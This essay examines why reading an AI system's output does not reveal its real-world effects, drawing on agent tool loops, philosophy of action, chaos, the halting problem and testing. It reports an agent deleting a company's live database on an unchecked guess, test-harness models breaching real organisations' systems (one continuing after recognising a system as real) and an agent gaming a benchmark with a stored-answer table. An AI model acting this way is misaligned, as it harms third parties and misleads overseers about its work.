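# Knowing an AI system's outputs versus knowing what those outputs would do

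## What it means to know an output, an action and a consequence

A language model is a computer program that takes text as input and produces text as output. Anyone who has the program and the input can run it and read the output. But reading the output is not enough to know what would happen if someone ran the code in it or carried out the plan, because the effect also depends on facts about the world outside the program. This matters for AI safety because companies now connect language models to software that executes commands, edits files and issues refunds, and an evaluator (the person or program that must decide whether an output is good or safe to act on) may have only the text to go by.

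On many computers, running `rm *` in a command window deletes the files in the current folder, apart from hidden files and subfolders. A beginner can learn in a minute that `rm` removes files and the star stands for every visible name in the folder. But they can't tell from the line how much they would lose by running it, because that depends on which folder they run it in and whether a backup exists.

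### From input to text

A model handles text in short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, set out the steps. The program turns the input into tokens and combines them with the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training has set. The result of this arithmetic is one score, z, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

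p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature; a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. In the tutorial's toy example, the input is "refund order please" and the vocabulary has four tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A procedure called a decoder then picks one token. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable one, while a sampling decoder draws at random according to these probabilities, so it would deny this request about once in fifty runs. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

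The random draws come from an algorithm that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. The weights, decoding settings, input and seed therefore determine the output, provided that the arithmetic comes out the same each time. On shared hardware it sometimes doesn't, because computers round intermediate results, and the rounding can vary with the other requests that a server processes in the same batch. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment that ran one fixed prompt through Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with greedy decoding. The output matched that of a solitary run in batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts, but in a batch of 8 it diverged at the 58th token. This shows that batch size can change the output, but one prompt is too few to estimate how often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*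 (2025) also attributes differences between greedy runs to numerical precision, which a fixed seed does not control.

All this matters to someone who wants to predict an output by running a second copy of the model, but much less to an evaluator who can hold back the output until they have read it, because they don't need a second run.

### From text to action

Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." An application's developer lists the available operations, or tools, in the model's input, along with the required form of a request for each. When the model produces a request in that form, ordinary software reads it, performs the operation and adds the result to the input for the model's next run. Without such software, a model can write an email but cannot send it.

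*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this machinery in OpenAI's coding agent. An agent is a model inside a loop of this kind. The tool that runs commands has one field for the command and another for the working folder. A request to run `rm *` would put those characters in the first field and perhaps a folder's path in the second. The agent software also adds the current folder's path to the model's input as a line of text, but the path doesn't show what the folder contains or whether anyone has copied it elsewhere. The input includes those facts only if a person or an earlier command has put them there.

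An AI system can also move money by outputting text. Hydari and Iqbal's running example is a customer-support agent with tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and credits, and passing a case to a human. To start a refund, the agent writes a short piece of structured text that names a tool and an order, and the payment system then issues the refund. A few tokens determine which tool the text names, so a small difference in wording can change the business decision.

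An output is the text, code or command that a model produces for a given input. An action is an output that someone or something has put into effect. A consequence is what happens in the world as a result of the action. For example, the text `rm *` is an output, its execution is an action, and the missing files are the consequence. Usage elsewhere is looser. Bolin counts the code that an agent has written to a user's disk as its "output", although by then a tool has acted and the disk has changed.

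### Three questions and a notation for them

Someone who must decide whether to let a system act can ask what the system will output, what will happen if that output takes effect, and whether that result is good. In symbols:

- the output is y = f(x, r), where f is the model with its weights and decoding settings, x is the input and r is the random seed (strictly, r must also cover the numerical conditions just described);
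- the consequence o follows the probability distribution P(o | y, s), where s is the world state, meaning the facts outside the model on which the effect of y depends;
- the value of the consequence is U(o).

For `rm *`, s includes the folder, its contents, the backups and whether the account has permission to delete anything. The second line is a probability distribution because chance and other people's choices can still affect the result, however fully one describes s. U expresses what matters to the evaluator or to the people the evaluator acts for. Two people may agree entirely on o and still disagree about U. For example, someone about to sell a laptop wants the files gone beyond recovery, but a student with a thesis in the same folder does not.

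The world state s is not an argument of f. If x and r stay fixed and someone unplugs the backup drive, the model still produces the same `rm *`, although running it is now far more dangerous. Facts about the world influence the output only through x, if someone has written them there, or through the weights, if the training data recorded them. The equations in Hydari and Iqbal have the same structure. Software parses the output into an action, and the agent's next observation is a function of that action and the current state of the environment. That function covers only what the agent observes, which can be much less than what happens. `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so an agent may receive an empty reply after deleting a year's work.

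An evaluator who is unsure of s has to average over the possibilities. The expected value of acting on y is

Σ_s P(s) Σ_o P(o | y, s) U(o),

where P(s) is the evaluator's own degree of belief in each state of the world. Suppose the evaluator is 95% confident that the current folder holds only scratch files and gives 5% to its holding 200 hours of work with no backup. The expected loss from `rm *` is then 10 hours. Reading the command again, however carefully, leaves that figure where it was. Looking at the folder changes it to 0 or to 200.

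A system may choose its outputs by predicting their results. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this kind of consequentialism as modelling the conditional relationship P(Y|X) and selecting an X that makes Y likely. Arbital's X corresponds to y here, and its Y to some feature of o. Such a system estimates what its outputs would do from whatever x and its weights contain about s, and that estimate may be wrong. But a system can fit the expression y = f(x, r) without making such an estimate. A program that picks the most likely next token has an output whether or not its scores depend on predicted consequences. An observer can also sometimes predict a result without predicting the outputs that lead to it.

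### What it costs to answer the first question

For the first question there is a known procedure, and its price is easy to estimate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts one multiplication and one addition per active weight for each token. ("Active" matters because some models use only part of their weights for any one token.) A model with 100 billion weights, all active, that produces 1,000 tokens therefore needs about

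2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations.

The figure leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. It also leaves out reading the input, which adds about the same number of operations per token.

How long this takes depends on the hardware. The post *How much AI inference can we do?* gives the listed speed of Nvidia's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations a second, at which the example would take about two thirds of a second. The post explains that such an estimate is too optimistic because moving the weights out of memory usually takes longer than doing the arithmetic. By Epoch AI's figures, a newer system, a rack of 72 GB200 chips, could perform the 2 × 10¹⁴ operations in about 0.3 milliseconds at peak speed. But in ordinary generation the tokens come one after another, and each requires a pass over the weights,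 which occupy 50 gigabytes at half a byte each. At the rack's listed memory speed, 1,000 passes take about 87 milliseconds, some 300 times as long as the arithmetic. Commercial services run slower still. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, which would mean waiting up to half a minute for the 1,000 tokens.

Someone who has this procedure can run the model but cannot predict its answer just by thinking, because working it out with pencil and paper at one operation a second would take more than six million years.

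The estimate covers a single call to the model. An agent makes many calls, and between them its tools return information about the world. If its first output is a command to list the files in a folder, the listing becomes part of the next input, so the second output depends on s through the first. To work out a whole session in advance, one would have to predict what every tool will return or replace the live results with recorded ones. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, setting a seed does not stop a web page or a database row from changing.

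### A deletion whose text everyone could read

There is no comparable procedure for the second question, because someone first has to find out the relevant parts of s. A deletion in April 2026 shows how hard that can be. A coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, sent the company's cloud host, Railway, a single request that deleted the storage volume holding the company's live database. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab prints the command almost in full: a web address, an access token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier.

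The output was public, but for days the people most concerned did not know its consequence. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, the founder, Jer Crane, worked for two days straight to rebuild records from a three-month-old backup and recent transaction statements. Railway's first messages had suggested that neither the database nor its backups were recoverable. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps off-site disaster backups even for customers who haven't set up their own, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Railway has since changed its system so that a deletion made with the same request can be undone within 48 hours.

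PC Gamer reports that the agent, when asked for an explanation, produced text saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not verified this. An explanation generated afterwards is weak evidence of what led to the request, but the mistake it describes is about s. The request was well formed and carried a valid token, and Railway's software did what the request specified.

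### Correct answers and their effects

Whether an output is correct is a different question from what it would do, and can sometimes be answered without any knowledge of the world. If the input asks for 17 × 23 and the output is 391, anyone can check the answer by multiplying, without knowing who asked or why. Similarly, a checker can verify a formal proof by testing whether each line follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules. These checks may be long or difficult, but correctness in such cases depends only on x and y, not on s.

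Whether an output is correct in this sense does not determine its effects. If a model is asked which command deletes the visible files in the current folder, `rm *` is a correct answer, but a person who runs it in the wrong folder still loses their files. An incorrect sum does no damage if nobody uses it. The number 391 is harmless in an exercise book but may be costly on an invoice if someone multiplied the wrong quantities.

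Many questions of correctness depend on facts about the world. The statement "last night's backup succeeded" is correct only if the backup did succeed, which no one can tell from the sentence alone. Some questions about a script can be answered from its code and the rules of its programming language, such as whether it deletes every file older than thirty days. But whether it deletes only files that their owner no longer needs also depends on what is in the files and what the owner needs.

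## Why the same output can have different effects

Philosophers of action have long argued over the related question of how many things a person does when one movement has several results. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) describes a man who moves his arm up and down on a pump handle, filling a house's water tank with poisoned water. He is moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the people in the house. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, a book on the debate that followed, quotes Anscombe's answer that all this is one action, because moving his arm "is, in these circumstances, operating the pump". Anscombe repeats "in these circumstances" for the water supply and again for the poisoning.

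The symbol s stands for circumstances like these. If the water were clean, the same movement would only fill the tank, and if the pipe had come loose, it wouldn't even do that. Anscombe also points out that people may know what they are doing under some descriptions but not others. A man who hasn't heard about the poison knows that he is pumping water but not that he is poisoning anyone, and he won't find out by paying closer attention to his arm.

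In Donald Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, warns a prowler that somebody is at home. Davidson counted this as one action with several descriptions. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, since one can stretch the description of an action to include more of its results or squeeze it back to the first movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* quotes Davidson's conclusion that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". Likewise, a language model only produces text, and the effects of that text depend on software, people and circumstances. Davidson also counted a movement as an action only if it was intentional under some description. That condition is harder to apply to a language model's output, because a command that a computer executes has its effects whether or not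 anything intended them.

Alvin Goldman, by contrast, counted flipping the switch and warning the prowler as two acts. On his theory, as Pfeifer sets it out, an act consists of a person's having a certain property at a certain time, and these are two different properties. To explain how such acts are related, Goldman proposed a relation called generation, which comes in four kinds. In causal generation, flipping the switch makes the light go on, so the person has also turned on the light. In conventional generation, a rule makes one act count as another, as when putting an arm out of a car window counts as signalling a turn. In simple generation, the circumstances are enough, as when someone jumps six feet three inches and thereby outjumps George, who has just jumped six feet. Augmentation only adds detail, as when running a mile generates running it at eight miles an hour.

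Pfeifer sides with Davidson. An evaluator doesn't need to choose between Davidson and Goldman, because on either view facts beyond the movement determine which of the longer descriptions are true. But Goldman's kinds are a useful reminder that AI outputs don't always have their effects through machinery. The words "I accept" can create a contract through a legal rule. A bid of £500 wins an auction because the next highest bid was £480, which the text of the winning bid doesn't show.

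The debate also raised a puzzle about time. If Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight, it sounds wrong to say at one o'clock that Donald has killed him, although Donald has nothing left to do. Similarly, a model's output may sit complete in a file, where anyone could read it, for months before it does any harm.

### Two senses of "behaviour"

People who write about AI use "behaviour" both for the text a model produces and for the effects of that text, so the claim that a model behaves the same way in testing and in use is ambiguous. If the model produces the same commands in both settings, the claim is true of the text but may be false of the effects. For example, the test machine may have held dummy files, while the working one holds a company's accounts.

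Psychologists had a comparable dispute about animals. The American psychologist Edward Tolman wanted his field to study molar behaviour, such as a rat running through a maze to reach food, rather than the molecular "muscle-twitches" that make it up (reference entry *Tolman, Edward*). According to a review of his 1932 book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, he held that molar behaviour has properties that nobody could infer from the molecular facts alone, at least with the knowledge of the time.

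The parallel with AI outputs is only partial. Tolman identified molar behaviour by its purpose and by what the animal had learned to expect, but a text can have effects that nobody intended. Tolman was also describing a limit on what one could infer from an organism's physics and physiology, whereas a reader who understands every character of an AI output may still lack facts about somebody else's computer.

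Someone who had the text a model would produce for every possible input and seed still could not mark every output as simply harmful or harmless. The output `rm *` would need both marks, because harm depends on the pair (y, s), the output and the state of the world. Even if only ten yes-or-no facts about the world mattered, each output could be paired with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Software that screens text for danger can still work well where the state hardly matters. For example, a recipe that calls for death cap mushrooms is dangerous to almost anyone who cooks and eats it. The text of a routine command to copy, send, pay or delete gives such software far less information about harm.

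In another of Anscombe's examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopping list doesn't match the basket, the shopper bought the wrong things, but if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. A log of an AI agent's commands resembles the shopping list, because it records what the agent requested. Anyone who wants to know what happened also needs a record like the detective's, which has to come from the systems that the commands reached.

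### Four kinds of missing knowledge

An evaluator who has read an output may be unable to tell what it would do for quite different reasons.

An evaluator may be unable to tell what an output would do because they lack facts about the state of the world. Suppose an email agent drafts the one-word reply "Approved". Sending it might confirm a lunch booking or release a payment, depending on what the recipient had asked. The evaluator understands the word and knows how payments work, but needs the earlier message to tell which effect the reply would have.

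An evaluator may have the facts of a case without knowing how an output would cause harm. For example, a model writes a breakfast plan that includes grapefruit juice for a patient whose file shows a prescription for simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Grapefruit juice slows the breakdown of simvastatin and can raise its level in the blood enough to cause harm. The plan looks healthy to an evaluator who has the patient's file but doesn't know about this interaction. Asking a pharmacist would help them find the problem, but reading more of the file would not.

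Someone may also know the facts and the rules but lack the computing power to work out what follows from them. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a discussion page from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives the example of chess. Both players see the whole board and the rules fit on a page or two, yet people play far from perfectly, and the best machine has beaten the best human since 1997. A person looking at a strong program's move may have all the relevant information and still not see why it wins. More computation helps here, but some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning no general procedure can answer them, however long it runs.

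Finally, the evaluator may not know the starting conditions precisely enough. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow so fast that predictions soon fail, even with the right equations and a fast computer. AI Impacts works this out for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each with radius R, stand in a triangle with gaps of at least L between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces off each disk like light off a mirror.

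Let b be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of a disk, and θ the angle at which it meets the surface. Then b = R sin θ. If the player is unsure of b by a small amount db, the uncertainty in the angle is dθ, where

db = R cos θ · dθ.

The bounce turns the ball through 2θ, so two paths that differed by db now diverge at an angle of 2dθ. By the time they reach the next disk, at least a distance L away, they are at least

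2L · dθ = (2L / (R cos θ)) · db ≥ (2L / R) · db

apart. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the factor 2L/R is 5, and after N bounces the uncertainty has grown at least 5^N times. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm

after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the disk or miss it.

Better instruments help very little. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the ball's path becomes unpredictable by the fourth bounce. Making the launcher a thousand times as accurate adds only about four bounces, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce (5⁴ is 625 and 5⁵ is 3,125). Quantum mechanics also limits how far anyone can improve on atomic precision, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

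This last limit also applies to the AI system. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* uses it to argue against stories in which a superintelligent machine makes one remark to a person and sets off a long chain of events that ends in catastrophe exactly as planned, because a chaotic process would intervene somewhere along the chain. This argument works against plans that need exact foresight at every link, but many plans don't need it. The page notes that no one can forecast the weather more than about ten days ahead, while historical averages remain informative for much longer. Someone who wanted to steer the weather could also adjust their interventions each day. Professional pinball players, as AI Impacts observes, avoid the disks where they can. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that brings it back.

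An agent that can observe results and correct its course needs less foresight than one that must write a complete plan in advance. The evaluator's job is no easier, though, because approving the first step still leaves them to judge corrections that no one has written yet.

Many outputs take effect only because a person reads them. AI Impacts suggests that human brains are partly chaotic, in which case no one could predict exactly how a given reader will respond. This part of its argument is more speculative, and AI Impacts acknowledges that people are often predictable and that researchers have trouble telling chaos from noise in recordings of whole-brain activity. Evaluators also rarely need to know a reader's exact response. A bank, for example, can estimate what share of its customers would fall for a fraudulent email without predicting how each one would respond.

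### A simulation with a live connection

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a case in which an internet connection made the difference between an exercise and an attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model plays "capture the flag", which means breaking into another machine on a network and retrieving a hidden piece of information. The scenario is fictional, and the tests measure what the model can do before Anthropic releases it. In all the affected runs, Anthropic told the model in the prompt that the environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but the connection was live. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, knew this, because they had misunderstood each other.

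As a result, three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

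The search covered 141,006 recorded runs. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents. The text of the harmful commands had been on file for up to three months before anyone at Anthropic knew what the commands had done.

In one test, the fictional target company shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 targeted the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but the model continued. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped after its reasoning identified the target as real.

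The Mythos 5 run is the clearest example of a correct prediction about an action's effects combined with a mistake about which state the action is taken in. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, and that this was "NOT okay". In the notation used for `rm *`, that is a correct estimate of P(o | y, s) for the state in which the connection is live. The model later concluded that it was in the other state, a staged environment. It took the calendar date, 2026, as proof of this, and it treated genuine security certificates as fakes because it did not recognise who had issued them. When automated scanners began to install the package, the model treated them as part of the exercise.

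A human evaluator who shared the assumption in the prompt could have read the same commands and approved them. But reading the full transcripts could have helped, because they also included the tools' replies, which in these runs contained clues that the systems were real. Anthropic's list of measures that might have exposed the fault sooner includes monitoring the logs live and checking every route to the internet before the tests began.

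Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's conduct and what its developers want). That reading fits the research model best. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because the missing fact appeared during the run and did not change the outcome. Anthropic attributes this to the model believing that the real company was part of the challenge. Anthropic also warns against drawing conclusions from comparing three models in three different tests.

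Most of what the public knew at the end of July came from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the story is told. Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* both take their main facts from Anthropic's post. Axios added a correction clarifying that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not "escaped"; a misunderstanding had left the connection open. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was still under way, and Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

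### One fault shared by many runs

When many runs depend on the same fact about the world, an average risk per run can be badly misleading. Suppose there is a probability of 0.05 that a test environment is connected to the internet when it should be sealed off, and that, if it is, a run does harm with probability 0.6. The risk per run is

0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03.

Over 1,000 runs, the expected number of harmful runs is 30. If each run had its own separately built environment, with an independent chance of a fault, the actual number would almost certainly fall between 14 and 46. The chance that none of the 1,000 runs caused harm would be 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in ten trillion.

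If all 1,000 runs instead share one environment, the expected number of harmful runs is still 30. But planning for 30 would be a mistake, because the actual number will be either zero or about 600. There is a 0.95 probability that the seal holds and no runs are harmful, and a 0.05 probability that it has failed and about 600 are.

Sharing an environment also changes what operators can infer from a clean record. If the seal had failed, the probability of checking after every run and finding no harm in the first ten would be 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, ten clean runs therefore reduce the chance that the seal has failed from 5% to roughly one in 180,000. This inference doesn't apply to a second environment that another contractor built. It also assumes that harm is common once the seal has failed. If only one run in 1,000 did harm in an unsealed environment, ten clean runs would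 leave the 5% almost unchanged.

Knowing whether an output caused harm also depends on someone checking. No one reported any harm from Anthropic's tests between April and July, but this was not evidence of safety, because the organisations Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions and Anthropic had not yet searched its records. The real numbers are very different from those in the example. Only six of the 141,006 runs led to the incidents, and four of those six came from a single test scenario. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had a live connection, so readers can't calculate how likely a fault was to cause harm.

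Testing the connection directly takes the same effort whether ten runs depend on it or 10,000, and operators can repair any fault they find before the runs start.

### Whether anyone ever knows the consequences

A sceptic may reply that none of this is special to AI, since nobody knows all the consequences of anything. The philosopher James Lenman used this point in 2000 to argue against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. Even a trivial act can affect who meets whom and when, and so which children are born. Those children have descendants, whose lives affect others in turn. A person can therefore foresee only a tiny part of an act's effects, and has no idea whether the rest will be good or bad. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

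Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that some cases are less troubling than they look. If leaving home a minute later might lead to the birth of a tyrant, it might just as easily prevent one, and the evidence favours neither. Write the difference in expected value between acting and not acting as

Δ = Δ_near + Δ_far,

where Δ_near covers the effects that one can foresee and Δ_far all the others. When the possibilities on each side balance in this way, Δ_far has an expected value of zero and Δ_near decides the matter. Greaves thought other cases much harder. Preventing deaths from malaria, for instance, may affect the size of a population, and there are serious arguments that this would be good in the long run and serious arguments that it would be bad. These don't cancel, and no one has an agreed way to weigh them.

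Most decisions that an evaluator of AI outputs faces are of the easier sort, which don't require predicting long-term effects. Someone about to run `rm *` needs to know whether the folder holds anything that exists nowhere else. The man at the pump needs to know whether the water is poisoned, and Anthropic needed to know whether its test machines could reach the internet. Each of these is a present fact that someone could check and that would be enough to change the decision, so uncertainty about the distant future doesn't justify skipping the check.

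For other outputs no such fact exists. If a model drafts a tax reform or a ten-year plan for a hospital system, most of the important effects build up slowly and work against each other, which puts the evaluator in something like the position Greaves describes for malaria. The practical answer also assumes that the evaluator knows which fact to check. People who buy a portable air conditioner may never think to ask where the air comes from to replace what it blows out of the window. Anthropic and Irregular could have tested their connection at any time from April onwards, but both believed they already knew the answer.

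## What the text of a program tells you about what it will do

Computer code is the clearest case in which to ask how much a text tells its reader. An evaluator can read every character, and the rules of the programming language fix what each instruction does. But someone can understand every line of a program and still not know what it will do. Imagine a short program that works through all positive whole numbers a, b and c and all whole numbers n greater than 2, and stops if it ever finds

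aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

A student could spend an afternoon writing a program that searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stops if it finds them. The program would never stop, because no such numbers exist. Pierre de Fermat claimed this in the seventeenth century, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Until then nobody knew whether the program would stop, and no fact about the computer or its files would have told them. Running the program would not have settled the question either, because a program that has run for a year may still stop the next day.

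### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The Fermat program is one instance of the halting problem, which is to decide, given the text of a program P and an input w, whether P will eventually stop if someone runs it on w. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every P and w.

The proof starts by supposing that someone has such a program, H. They could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when its input is its own text. D loops for ever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H outputs about that run. H is wrong in both cases, so no correct H can exist.

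The same limit applies to whether a program does damage, which evaluators usually care about more than whether it stops. For any program P and input w, we can write a program R that runs P on w inside an interpreter that discards everything P produces, and then issues the command `rm *`. R issues the deletion if and only if P halts on w. A checker that could determine, for every program, whether it would ever issue `rm *` could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

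Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. His theorem concerns properties that depend only on the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input and on which inputs it never stops. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, call such a property extensional: if two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does, and decidable if some program always finishes and gives the right answer in every case. For any language that can express all computable functions, Rice's theorem states:

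An extensional property of programs is decidable if and only if it is trivial.

The proof uses a program much like R. Let Π be an extensional property that is not trivial, and suppose that programs which never halt lack it. (If they have it, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Some program Q must have Π. Given any P and w, build this program:

R(x): run P on w, discard the result, then run Q on x.

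If P halts on w, R computes the same function as Q and so has Π. If P doesn't halt on w, R never halts on any input and so lacks Π. Anyone who could decide Π for every program could therefore solve the halting problem.

The theorem doesn't cover questions about the text itself, such as whether a program has more than 1,000 lines or contains the letters `rm`. A simple search answers those, but an evaluator can't rely on it to predict what the program will do. A program may contain `rm` only in a comment, which the computer ignores, or it may assemble the command from separate letters while it runs.

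### What an evaluator can still decide

Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but they don't make any particular program impossible to analyze, as the Fermat example shows. Cousot and colleagues define a verifier as a program that takes another program and a claim about it, always finishes, and returns either "true" or "don't know". A verifier is sound if it returns "true" only for true claims. By Rice's theorem, no sound verifier can confirm every true claim of an extensional, non-trivial kind. But whenever people find a true claim that a sound verifier misses, they can add that program and claim to a list the verifier checks first. The result is a better verifier that is still sound, so no sound verifier is the best possible one.

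An evaluator can also refuse to run any program the verifier doesn't pass. They will then never run a program that breaks the claim, but they will also reject some that would have been fine. These rejections matter little if an AI system can write another version in a minute, because the evaluator can keep asking for a simpler program until one passes. An answer of "don't know" is much less useful when the program already runs a hospital's admissions.

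Programmers can restrict the language too. If every loop must fix its number of repetitions before it starts, and programs can't call themselves, then all programs halt. Other questions may still be undecidable. For example, a program can take a number x, run another program P on an input w for x steps, and return 1 if P has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but deciding whether it returns 1 for some x means deciding whether P halts on w, which is the halting problem.

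Limiting the inputs as well makes every such question decidable in principle, because someone could try every input. At a billion runs a second, checking a program that takes a single 32-bit number takes about four seconds, but checking one that takes a 64-bit number takes about 585 years. A real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorems don't apply to it, but even a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many to check.

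A time limit is often the most practical restriction. Cousot and colleagues point out that anyone can decide whether a program halts on a given input within n steps by running it for n steps. They use this to show that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. A verifier can confirm any correct limit it is given, but no algorithm can find the exact number of steps for every program, or report that the program never halts, because that would require solving the halting problem.

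Even if you knew exactly what function a program computes, you would be missing much of what happens when someone runs it. As with `rm *`, what a user loses to a deletion script depends on the files. If a program loads an outside package (a dependency) without fixing its version, the same text can run different instructions next week. Even if a program converts doses to milligrams correctly, a nurse may read the figure as micrograms and act on it. In the earlier notation, the program is y, and the files, the installed packages and the nurse are all part of s.

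### Predicting a single run

It is much easier to predict what a program will do on one given input than on all of them. CRUXEval, a test that Alex Gu and colleagues published in 2024, measured how well language models could predict the output for one input by reading the code. It uses 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines each. GPT-4 gave the right output for 81% of them when it reasoned step by step. When it was given the output and had to find an input that would produce it, it succeeded on 75%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are out of date.

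Meta's Code World Model, released in 2025, has 32 billion weights and learned partly from traces, which are records of Python programs running. A trace lists the values of the variables after each line. If a function starts with a total of 0 and adds 2 and then 5, the trace lists the total as 0, then 2, then 7. Training on traces gives a model many examples of what code does, whereas ordinary training data mostly contains the code alone.

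An evaluator has little need to predict what a self-contained ten-line function will do, because they can run it in isolation. Predictions are more useful when a run would be slow, expensive or dangerous. An evaluator looking for a flaw also doesn't know which input will trigger it, so CRUXEval's task of finding an input that produces a given output is closer to their problem than predicting the output from a given input.

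### What passing a test establishes

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If it passes, the program gave the right result on that input under the conditions of the test. Anything more requires a reason to think that the untested inputs are similar. Suppose the program fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use, and testers draw n of those inputs at random. The probability that it passes every test is

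(1 − p)ⁿ.

A program that fails 1% of the time (p = 0.01) has about a 0.05 probability of passing 300 tests in a row (n = 300), so 300 clean tests are fairly good evidence that a program fails less than 1% of the time. The calculation doesn't apply if somebody wrote the program to pass those particular tests.

AI coding agents often work in just this way, writing code, running the tests and revising until they pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how misleading the results can be. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task the agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. The researchers keep back another set that combines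 the same features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires the combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. The measure is the gap

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Almost all the agents had visible scores close to the maximum, but their hidden scores varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, but length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

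The most extreme case that Zhao and colleagues describe comes from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. OpenAI's Codex agent put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then looked up each program in the table and produced instructions to print the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE, the search software that controlled the run, selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. (Three of the four SpecBench researchers also worked on AIDE.)

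In this case, reading the code would have worked better than testing it. A programmer who opened the file could have seen that it had no parser and was mostly a table of stored answers. But such tricks were rare. More often, the agents wrote separate pieces that worked alone but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. To notice this bug, a reader would have to trace data through several parts of a large program.

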